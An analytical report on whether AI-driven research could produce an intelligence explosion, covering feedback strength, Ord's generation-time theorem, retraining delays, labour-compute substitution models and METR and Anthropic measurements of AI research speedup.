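Steve Newman, a software engineer, argues in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* that a feedback loop can easily die out. He imagines a manufacturer that spends $5 million on research to make a $10 million-a-year process 3% more efficient. The company can put the $300,000 it saves each year into more research, which creates a feedback loop, but it needs more than 16 years just to recover the original cost. Real companies reinvest their profits in research all the time, and none has taken over the world economy by doing so.

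Newman's other examples are teachers, who teach future teachers, and chips, which run the software that engineers use to design better chips. Neither loop has led to runaway growth. Newman expects AI to follow an S-curve, or several in a row, in which rapid growth levels off when it reaches some limit. One possible limit is training data, because text written by people may not help much in training AI to outperform people.

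These examples show that loops with F below 1 are common, but they don't establish the value of F for AI. A chip designer with a faster computer still does most of the thinking, whereas an AI that does all the research is both the tool and the designer. Newman accepts that AI might be an exception and argues only that an explosion is not inevitable. The Jones equation supports that conclusion, since F can be above or below 1 depending on quantities that nobody has measured well.

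Newman also proposes watching whether AI progress continues only because research spending keeps rising exponentially, which would count against a takeoff. This test is less informative than it looks, because while people do the research, steady progress needs growing effort whenever β is above 0, even if the return is 3. Takeoff depends on whether efficiency grows faster than the effort behind it.

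Newman is right that the loop must weaken eventually, because there is a physical limit to what software can do with a fixed number of chips. Eth and Davidson agree, but see no reason to expect that limit to lie just above human ability. They point out that the first AI able to do all AI research would probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses before adulthood, which suggests that software has a lot of room to improve.

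Even a weakening loop can produce large changes if it starts fast. Eth and Davidson consider AI that has taken over all AI research and at first doubles the quality of its software in a month. With a return of 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows from the start, but software still becomes about 30 times as good in ten months. With a return of 3, the same four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

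## How the length of each improvement cycle limits acceleration

In Eth and Davidson's example with a return of 3, AI software soon doubles in quality every five days. For each doubling to speed up the next, developers would have to find improvements, build them into a new model and put that model to work on research within five days. In early 2025, training a leading model took about three months. The example's equations don't include this delay, so in them every gain is useful as soon as someone finds it.

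Generation time is how long one full round of the feedback loop takes, from an AI's work on its successor to the successor's own work. Ord took the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear reactions, where it means the average time between one generation and the next. It determines how soon each further gain arrives, whereas feedback strength determines the gain's size. Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that generation time determines whether growth can ever become infinite.

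Even audio feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker has a generation time. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Those steps are too short to matter, but the steps in AI development can last for months.

### An example with gains of 1.5x

Suppose each round makes AI 1.5 times as efficient. If every round takes six months, efficiency grows 2.25-fold a year for ever.

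Now suppose each gain also shortens the next round in proportion, so a 1.5x gain makes the next round a third shorter. The first five rounds take 6, 4, 2.7, 1.8 and 1.2 months, or 15.6 months in total, and efficiency rises 7.6-fold. The sixth would take 0.8 months, but suppose no round can take less than one month. Every later round then takes one month, and growth is exponential again, at about 130-fold a year (1.5¹²).

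Without that floor, the rounds would go on shrinking by a third, and the total length of all of them would be

6 / (1 − 2/3) = 18 months

Infinitely many rounds would fit into a year and a half, and efficiency would become infinite.

| Rounds completed | Efficiency | Months, if every round takes six | Months, if rounds shrink to one month | Months, if rounds shrink without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
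| 1 | 1.5x | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 3.4x | 18 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| 5 | 7.6x | 30 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| 10 | 58x | 60 | 20.6 | 17.7 |
| 17 | 985x | 102 | 27.6 | 18.0 |

The floor rules out infinite growth, but it delays a nearly 1,000-fold gain by less than ten months. Shortening the rounds matters far more, since the same gain would take eight and a half years if every round lasted six months. The example assumes that every round produces a 1.5x gain, which requires AI's growing help to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

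### Why a fixed delay rules out infinite growth

If no round takes less than a month, at most 24 rounds fit into two years. Efficiency starts at a finite level and each round adds a finite amount, so it is still finite after two years. This holds for any other date and for gains of any finite size.

A model with continuous improvement can give a very different answer from one where improvements come in rounds. If efficiency A starts at 1 and follows the equation dA/dt = A², it reaches infinity after one unit of time. If the improvements instead come in rounds that each last one unit and add A², efficiency goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This is much faster than exponential growth, but it never produces a mathematical singularity, a time by which a quantity has passed every finite level.

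Real laboratories don't work in neat rounds, because researchers look for new improvements while the current model is still training. Ord covers this case with an equation in which progress depends on how good AI was some time T ago:

dA/dt = f(A(t − T))

During any period of length T, the rate of progress depends only on AI's ability in the previous period. That ability was finite, so the gain is finite too, and a fixed delay again rules out a singularity.

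For the same reason, frequent releases don't prove that the generation time is short. A company with six staggered projects could release a model every month even if each model took six months to develop. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, which outsiders can't infer from release dates.

A short doubling time doesn't prove that efficiency will become infinite in finite time either. If efficiency grew by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in the first year and about 80-million-fold by the end of the second. The doubling time would shrink towards zero, but each round of improvement would still take a month, so efficiency would be finite on every date.

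### Ord's theorem

Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ the amount that it adds to A. The theorem is that

A has a singularity if and only if ΣTₙ converges and ΣΔAₙ diverges to +∞

Infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite time, which Ord calls the Zeno condition. Their gains must also add up to more than any finite amount, which he calls the boundlessness condition.

Suppose both conditions hold, and pick any level of A. Because the gains add up without limit, A passes that level after a finite number of rounds, all of which finish within the finite total time. A therefore passes every level by the end of that time. If the Zeno condition fails, only finitely many rounds finish by any date, so A is always finite. If the boundlessness condition fails, A stays below a fixed ceiling however many rounds there are. This happens when successive machines improve by 20%, 10%, 5% and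 so on, however short the rounds are.

Shorter and shorter rounds of improvement can produce a singularity even if the gain per round stays the same. Suppose AI's efficiency starts at 1 and each round adds 1, but the first round takes 12 months and each later round takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many rounds then fit into two years, so efficiency becomes infinite. However, an hour before the two years are up, AI is only 15 times as efficient as at the start. The rest of the growth would have to happen in that last hour, in rounds that soon last less than a second.

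Easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other, and Ord uses two extreme processes to show how sharp the boundary is. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n and multiplies A by 2 to the power A. If the unit is a year and A starts at 1, A has more than 600 digits after just over two years. Yet there is no singularity, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite total. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to A. This process has a singularity, but only after about 101 years, and A is still only about 70 after 50 years. Whether growth has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how fast or dangerous it is.

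### Solomonoff's model of faster chips

The best-known example of improvement cycles that get shorter is AI researchers running on the chips they design, as in Yudkowsky's thought experiment. In the usual version, successive doublings of computer speed take two years, one year, half a year and so on, leading to a singularity after four years.

This is a simplified version of a model in Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. The original concerned the cost of computing, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff expected human scientists to keep halving every four years. Once AI had doubled the size of the research community, the cost would halve every two years. His equations are

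dc/dt = s × x

dx/dt = k × c × x

Here c is the size of the research community, counting both people and AI, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. The constant k is set so that x doubles every four years when c is 1, and s is the yearly spending on AI researchers. If a year's spending at the starting price buys AI equal to the whole human community, c reaches infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.

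Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity, which he called "a bit high", but thought that 100-fold growth within 11 years was very likely. He saw the continued fall in costs as the critical assumption, since past falls had depended on radically new technologies such as transistors and integrated circuits. His equations also make every doubling equally hard, but Ord points out that chip progress has needed more and more researchers and money, which could cancel the gain from faster researchers.

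Another weakness is that nobody can produce a new generation of chips instantly. If each generation takes at least a year, the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes a year. After four years computers would be 8 times as fast, which is roughly what a steady doubling every 16 months would give.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the argument doesn't need exponential progress in chips. The rounds shrink quickly enough for a singularity if the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast. Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the technological singularity, thought a mathematical one unlikely. According to Ord, Kurzweil preferred a model with extremely fast but finite growth, because he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

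### What keeps rounds from shrinking

The stages of a round mostly run one after another, so the other stages limit how much speeding up one stage can shorten the round (Amdahl's law). Suppose finding improvements takes three months, training two and testing one. If AI makes the search for improvements 10 times as fast, the round shrinks from 6 months to 3.3, and even an instant search would leave 3 months. With a gain of 1.5x per round, yearly growth would rise from 2.25-fold to at most about 5-fold, unless AI also shortened training and testing.

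Experiments take time however fast the researchers think, and they use a lot of computing power. Epoch AI, citing media reports, says most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Researchers can often save time by running smaller experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But small experiments can miss gains that depend on scale.

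Training runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI finds that their length has grown about 1.2-fold a year among notable models since 2010. This doesn't show that long runs are unavoidable, because developers choose the length, and the best choice depends on how fast the technology is improving. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date and can't change its chips or methods during the run. Starting earlier allows more training, but with worse chips and methods. If these improve at a continuously compounded rate g, a run of length L provides effective compute proportional to

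L × e^(−gL)

which is largest when L = 1/g. If progress is 3-fold a year, the best length is about 11 months. At 130-fold a year, it is about two and a half months. Epoch AI likewise uses trends in hardware and software to estimate how long the longest sensible run is. So faster progress would itself give developers a reason to shorten training.

Testing may be harder to shorten, because a developer who wants to know how an AI handles long projects has to let it finish some. Training data could also slow each round. Developers now get good data largely from human work, according to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). Beyond human level, AI would have to make better data than any that exists. Forethought expects this to slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it.

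### Fast loops and slow loops

Generation times differ greatly between kinds of improvement. Ord's examples range from decades for a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography (the technique that prints the finest patterns on advanced chips) to months for better pretraining and seconds for changes to an AI's scaffold. The scaffold, which Liu and colleagues call the harness, is everything around the model that helps it work, such as tools, memory and instructions.

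An AI that keeps redesigning its own scaffold might finish each round in seconds, but its underlying model stays the same, and Ord expects the gains to run out quickly. Such a loop would fail the theorem's boundlessness condition. Pretraining and new chips offer much more room for improvement, but each round takes a long time.

The two can work together, because each new model gives the fast loop something new to build on. Suppose a new model arrives every six months and is 1.5 times as good as the last, and new tools designed for it multiply that gain by 1.3 within a week. Progress is then 3.8-fold a year instead of 2.25-fold, but the pace still depends on when the next model arrives.

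Techniques applied after pretraining, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, can produce large improvements. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single technique often improved performance on particular tasks as much as using more than five times the training compute would, and occasionally as much as using about 100 times. They therefore think AI might keep improving for some time without retraining from scratch. But nobody has shown that such gains continue when the underlying model stays the same, so it is uncertain whether this could last long.

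### How much retraining slows an explosion

If developers have to retrain AI from scratch, they can use some of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. In Eth and Davidson's example, training runs take two months and training efficiency improves 30-fold. A developer could use a factor of 3 to cut the run to about three weeks and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more capable model. They conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because runs could approach zero length if each were somewhat shorter than the last.

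That conclusion depends on what "somewhat" means. If every run is 10% shorter than the one before, all the runs together take only ten times as long as the first. But runs of 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.25 months and so on also keep getting shorter, without ever falling below one month. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that shortening the runs might use up too much of the progress needed to keep the explosion going.

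Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would delay acceleration. Its central assumption is that, once AI does all AI research, software must double in quality about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Halving the length of training as well takes one more doubling of efficiency, which is used to shorten the run instead of improving the model. The pace therefore doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. If one doubling of software would otherwise have been enough, two are now needed, so retraining matters most in the most explosive scenarios. The calculation also assumes that a shorter run can use as many chips at once. If more of the work had to happen in sequence, the delay could be much longer.

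A simple simulation in the same note gives larger delays. It starts when AI has just taken over all AI research and software is improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. The table shows how long the simulated software takes to reach infinity, although Forethought expects some other limit to stop its growth first.

| Software doublings before the pace doubles | Months without retraining | Months with retraining, first run 30 days | Months with retraining, first run 100 days |
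|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The simulated delays are longer mainly because training still takes one to three months when the explosion begins. The 20% estimate assumes that developers have already been shortening their training runs as AI gradually took over more research. Retraining would therefore slow progress more if AI took over research suddenly than if it did so gradually. The simulation also gives half of the compute to retraining, so part of the delay comes from having less compute for research.

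Forethought calls the note rough, and its simulation sets no minimum training time. Ord expects a minimum to exist, which would stop progress from approaching infinity but leave most of the earlier acceleration intact.

### Very fast growth without a singularity

Ord considers it plausible that an intelligence explosion would pass through several phases. Progress would at first be exponential, at the speed of human research. It would become faster than exponential as AI shortened the improvement cycles, then return to exponential growth at a much higher rate once the cycles could not get any shorter. Finally, it would level off as AI approached some limit on what it could achieve.

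In the example with gains of 1.5x, moving from human speed to machine speed raises growth from 2.25-fold to 130-fold a year. A laboratory one year behind the leader would at first have AI a little less than half as efficient. If both laboratories later grew at the higher rate and were still a year apart, the follower's AI would be less than a hundredth as efficient as the leader's.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours reports in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) that Ord thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, but that even a temporary speedup would be dangerous. If five years of progress happened in one, for instance, society could miss the chance to learn from weaker systems while the harm they cause is still manageable.

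## From faster researchers to faster progress

To fit five years of AI progress into one, AI would have to make researchers work far more than five times as fast. A speedup in coding shrinks at each step on the way to faster progress, because coding is only part of a researcher's job, researchers' work is only one input to finding compute multipliers, and compute multipliers are only one source of growth in capability.

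In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. On fairly standard assumptions, that increase would make research labour about 2.8 times as productive, compute multipliers arrive about 1.7 times as fast, and overall capability grow about 1.5 times as fast.

### Working backwards from doubled progress

Cotra did the calculation in the other direction in November 2026, starting from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that capability progress at the company had roughly doubled. Cotra calculated how much faster researchers must be working if AI caused the doubling.

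The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Suppose better algorithms normally supply a share s of the growth, and AI makes compute multipliers arrive m times as fast while training compute grows as before. Then

progress speedup = s × m + (1 − s)

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts s at about two thirds. Doubling overall progress then requires compute multipliers to arrive 2.5 times as fast, or 3 times as fast if s is only half. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the speedup and how much of it AI caused.

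The next step is from compute multipliers to labour. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a common way to combine the two inputs is the Cobb–Douglas formula from economics:

R = L^a × E^(1−a)

Here R is research effort, L is labour (including AI's help), E is compute for experiments, and a is the weight on labour, between 0 and 1. If labour becomes u times as fast and experiment compute doesn't change, research effort rises by a factor of u^a. Assuming that compute multipliers at first arrive faster in the same proportion,

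m = u^a, so u = m^(1/a)

When labour and compute matter equally, a is ½ and u is m², so labour must be 4 to 9 times as fast for compute multipliers to arrive 2 to 3 times as fast.

A labour speedup of 10 in this sense means that researchers think, read, type and talk ten times as fast. Ten times as many researchers would help much less, because they would duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved such a speedup by hiring any number of people.

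The weight on labour matters a lot. Redwood Research's best guess is 0.55, but it considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table uses s = 2/3.

| Weight on labour (a) | Labour speedup needed to double progress | Progress speedup from 4x labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21x | 1.3x |
| 0.5 | 6.3x | 1.7x |
| 0.55 | 5.3x | 1.8x |
| 0.7 | 3.7x | 2.1x |

When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, it gave a much higher requirement, estimating that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain of roughly 40x, ten times the 4x that its staff had reported in a survey. In this formula, that implies a weight on labour of only about 0.25. Redwood Research thought that a true 40x speedup would do much more than double progress, and suggested that Anthropic might be relying on an unpublished model or might not take its own survey literally.

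Cotra's last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute was just enough to keep progress steady. At twice the pace, researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, but the company can't hire any faster than before. AI's help must therefore keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months the labour speedup needed is about 10x, and calls this very uncertain.

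It could easily be higher. Suppose compute multipliers normally triple efficiency in a year, but have arrived 2.5 times as fast for the past six months. Efficiency is then 2.3 times what it would otherwise have been. With a return to research of 1 and no duplication of work, research effort must rise by a further factor of 2.3 to keep up the pace, which takes 5.2 times as much labour (2.3²). That brings the total to about 32x, compared with 6.3x at the start. With a return of 3, the total is only about 11x. Cotra's figure therefore fits an acceleration that began recently, or ideas that get harder to find fairly slowly.

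### If labour cannot replace experiments

The Cobb–Douglas formula assumes that sufficiently fast researchers can make up for any shortage of computing power, which may not be true in real research. With equal weights on labour and computing power, a 100-fold labour speedup always gives 10 times the research effort, even if the laboratory runs no more experiments than before.

A more general formula has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

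R = (a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. The two inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one limits the value of the other. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas.

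Take equal weights and a σ of ½, with both inputs starting at 1. Then ρ is −1 and

R = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/E)

This has the same form as Amdahl's law. If experiment compute stays at 1, a fourfold labour speedup raises research effort to 1.6 (Cobb–Douglas gives 2), and a ninefold speedup raises it to 1.8 (Cobb–Douglas gives 3). Research effort never reaches 2, however fast the researchers become. If algorithms supply two thirds of progress, the overall speedup stays below 1.67x, so AI could not double the rate of progress by speeding up labour alone.

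The two formulas are hard to tell apart when the speedup is small. Doubling labour multiplies research effort by 1.41 in one and 1.33 in the other, a difference too small to detect in any real laboratory. Redwood Research thinks Cobb–Douglas is roughly right for changes of up to about 30-fold and is less sure beyond that.

A researcher with more time can design experiments more carefully and learn from small ones what would otherwise take a large one. The best model in the TasteVal study needed less than half as much experiment compute as the best human expert, which is a form of substituting research skill for compute. But some ideas only show their value at large scale, so they still have to be tested there.

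In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over that time. If compute can easily replace labour, the companies should have responded by using much more compute per researcher, so Whitfill and Wu fitted the equation

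log(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × log(wage / price of compute)

They found a σ of 2.58, which means that the two are easy to substitute.

They then assumed that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the company's biggest training runs, so the input that matters is the number of such experiments a company can afford. The price of a calculation fell, but the biggest runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Under this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that faster researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

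The data are too weak to choose between these answers. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This practically assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed. The one-third figure is also hard to reconcile with a later estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices in another way, even the first result fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the dividing line.

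Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give research teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare the results. This would be expensive, so they also propose a cheaper version that varies AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

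### Trials and surveys

Randomised trials have found much smaller speedups than surveys have. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects and were allowed to use AI on a random selection of them. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. METR (2025) considered this misjudgement a much more robust finding than the slowdown, which applied to tools that are now long out of date.

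A follow-up began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) found that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. These figures are probably too low, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI were underrepresented. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

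Recorded hours have also become a less reliable measure of how long a task takes, because developers now often work on something else while an agent runs.

In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent said AI made their tasks 3x faster. Three questions about how much more valuable their work had become produced median answers from 1.4x to 2x. The difference matters because AI changes which tasks people choose. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project barely needed one.

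Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier misjudgements, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of 10x or more on at least two questions, and was confident that the two whose public results it could inspect had exaggerated. The sample was also unrepresentative, as only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

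Transcripts of people's work with AI avoid some of these problems. METR (2026) gave an AI model 5,305 coding-agent transcripts from seven of its technical staff and had it estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings per person ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. But the transcripts cover only tasks for which people chose to use an agent, so this method has the same weakness as asking people about speed.

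Anthropic's figures come from inside a leading company, which makes them more relevant but harder to check. In March 2026 it polled 130 research staff, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview gave them about 4x the output they would have had without AI. Anthropic says the question concerned projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some of the work, such as dashboards, that they did only because they had AI. It still expects the true gain to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing. At the time of the Mythos poll, Redwood Research guessed, with low confidence, that the true labour speedup was about 1.55x.

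According to Cotra, Anthropic staff were informally reporting gains of about 12x from the company's internal models by November 2026. Cotra notes that this closely matches the 10x the calculation requires. The match is encouraging but not strong evidence, because both numbers are rough and people have overestimated such gains before.

### Eight times as much code

Code output has the advantage that nobody has to guess it. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, calculated what an eightfold rise in merged code per person would imply. Suppose that coding took half of researchers' time before AI, that AI helps with nothing else, and that code and other work combine in a Cobb–Douglas formula. Then

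labour speedup = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

Extra code may be a poor substitute for thinking, planning and running experiments. Kwa therefore tried the CES formula, with σ now measuring how easily coding can replace other research work, and got almost the same answer.

| σ | How much faster AI must have made coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labour speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
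| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will spend less time coding once it becomes easy. They could then have produced eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would free a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they will spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speedup per hour is enough to explain the output. These two effects almost cancel, so the overall gain in productivity is similar in both cases.

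They cancel so neatly because of a coincidence. If M is the rise in code output, a small change in σ away from 1 changes the logarithm of the labour speedup in proportion to

(log M)²/2 − log M

using natural logarithms. This is zero when M is e², or about 7.4, which is close to 8. With a 50-fold rise in code, the answer would depend heavily on σ.

The eightfold rise also rules out the most extreme bottleneck, in which coding and other work must stay in fixed proportions. In that case, researchers could at most have doubled their code output by spending all the time they saved on more of both. A σ of 0.3 is technically possible, but only if AI made coding 114 times as fast and staff now spend 3.5% of their time on it.

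The estimate is much more sensitive to the assumption that coding took half of researchers' time. If the share was 30%, eight times the code gives a labour speedup of only 1.9x, and if it was 70%, the speedup is 4.3x. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about this share.

Lines of code are also a poor measure of the code's value, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers with AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. AI may also speed up routine code much more than the most important code, or lead people to write programs that nobody needs. Allowing for a smaller speedup on important code lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3x and 2.7x, and a correction of 1.83 for longer code lowers it to about 2x.

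Kwa settles on a labour speedup of about 2.5x from help with coding alone. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, thinks this estimate relies too heavily on one metric. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code output is closer to 2.5x, and the same formula gives a labour speedup of only 1.6x. But AI surely helps with some work besides coding. If it makes that work even 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's 2.83x becomes 3.2x.

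### What the measurements imply for progress

The next table shows the progress speedups that these labour speedups would produce if labour and experiment compute had equal weight and algorithms supplied two thirds of progress. It leaves out the extra difficulty of later ideas.

| Source of the estimate | Labour speedup | Progress speedup, Cobb–Douglas | Progress speedup, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
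| Technical workers, lowest median | 1.4x | 1.12x | 1.11x |
| Technical workers, highest median | 2x | 1.28x | 1.22x |
| Kwa, from merged code | 2.5x | 1.39x | 1.29x |
| Anthropic poll, March 2026 | 4x | 1.67x | 1.40x |
| Anthropic staff, informal, late 2026 | 12x | 2.64x | 1.56x |

Uncertainty about the labour speedup matters most at the low end of the table. At the high end, how well labour can replace experiments matters just as much. Depending on this, a 12-fold labour speedup could raise the rate of progress by about half or more than double it.

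The same conversion lowers the earlier estimate of feedback strength. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 9% per ECI point is right only if the fourfold gain in staff productivity was also a fourfold gain in research effort. If labour has only half the weight, research effort doubled over those 16 points, or grew about 4.4% per point. Feedback strength then falls from 0.59 to about 0.29, and ordinary accumulation accounts for 71% of long-run growth instead of 41%. However, the 4.4% is an average since early 2025, and the latest models may add much more per point.

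Experiment compute is also growing, which weakens the bottleneck. Kwa estimates that it triples each year, which is enough to raise research effort about 1.6-fold a year with a weight of 0.45. If compute rose eightfold in two years while labour became 3.5 times as fast, research effort would be 5.1 times as large. Progress wouldn't necessarily be 5.1 times as fast, because laboratories already needed rapid growth in compute to keep progress steady as ideas got harder to find.

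### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on his blog Interconnects, Nathan Lambert accepts that AI now helps to build AI, but thinks that too much is lost to friction for a fast takeoff. He writes that recursive self-improvement needs a closed loop in which each model brings larger gains than the last and friction doesn't build up. He expects friction to prevent this, so that progress looks more linear than exponential in hindsight.

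AI can automate only a narrow part of research, which is one source of friction. Agents are good at lowering a single number, such as a small model's loss, but a lower loss doesn't always make a model more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together while watching many measures at once. Lambert, who did a PhD between 2017 and 2022, remembers similar excitement then about AutoML, a field that tried to automate the design of neural networks but never changed the researcher's job.

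Lambert also expects sharply diminishing returns to running more agents. A researcher with three or four agents gets much more done, but few people can direct 30 or 40 well, and almost nobody could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of one model also tend to propose similar solutions. Finally, people decide who gets a company's computing power, and Lambert doubts they will hand billions of dollars' worth of it to an AI to run experiments from start to finish.

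The best reply is that AI doesn't need good judgement to speed up research a great deal. If most progress is incremental, as Anthropic argues, AI could do the incremental work while people spent nearly all their time choosing directions. Suppose choosing directions and judging results used to take 5% of researchers' time, and AI does everything else almost instantly. Researchers could then work up to 20 times as fast, which would make overall progress about 3.3 times as fast under the Cobb–Douglas assumptions in the table. If those tasks used to take a quarter of their time, researchers could work at most 4 times as fast, and progress would be at most 1.7 times as fast.

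So a lot depends on what share of research is judgement, and Anthropic's "single-digit fraction" is only a rough impression from a company with an interest in the answer. Anthropic adds that judgement may be just another skill that AI lacks at first and later acquires.

Lambert's point about crowds of agents is a strong objection to equating 10,000 agents with 10,000 researchers, but a weaker one to Cotra's calculation, which defines the speedup by the useful work done and so already excludes wasted work. The point about computing budgets is harder to answer, because better models alone don't remove the bottleneck at a company that won't let AI run large experiments.

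Losses weaken the feedback, but they don't by themselves make growth linear. While outside inputs keep growing exponentially, even weak feedback raises the long-run growth rate. On a scale like the ECI, exponential growth in efficiency appears as a straight line, so Lambert could be right that progress will look linear in hindsight, and the line could still be much steeper than it was before AI began to help.

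## Tests of whether AI progress is speeding itself up

On a chart of ECI scores over time, steady accumulation appears as a straight line. A one-off speedup in research, such as a doubling of staff, makes the line steeper for a while, and then the line returns to its old slope. Strong feedback makes the slope keep rising.

It is hard to tell a one-off speedup from a compounding one with only one year of data. The table illustrates this with the Jones equation, assuming a return to research of 1, no duplicated work, and outside inputs that alone would triple efficiency every year. In every row, research effort jumps once at the start, by just enough to make efficiency grow 1.9 times as fast as before over the first year. The rows differ in how strong the feedback is from then on.

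| Feedback strength (F) | Initial jump in research effort | Growth in year 1, compared with the old rate | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5x | 1.9x | 1.2x | 1.05x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 1.9x | 2.0x | 2.0x |
| 0.8 | 1.3x | 1.9x | 3.2x | 4.2x |
| 1 | 1.04x | 1.9x | 5.7x | 17x |

The four cases look the same after one year but differ widely after two. When F is 0.5, the line straightens at twice its old slope, and it stays that steep only because the feedback continues. When F is 0.8, growth speeds up for years before levelling off at five times the old rate. So even three years of rising growth wouldn't prove that progress had become self-sustaining.

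In principle, feedback could be detected within the first year. Without it, growth falls from 2.3 times the old rate in the first six months to 1.5 times in the next six, whereas when F is 1 it rises from 1.4 to 2.4 times. But a slope fitted to half as many models over half the time is almost three times as uncertain as the slope for the whole year, and the difference between two such slopes is about four times as uncertain. One company doesn't release enough models in a year to measure that difference.

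### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which covers about one year of faster progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent just over eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

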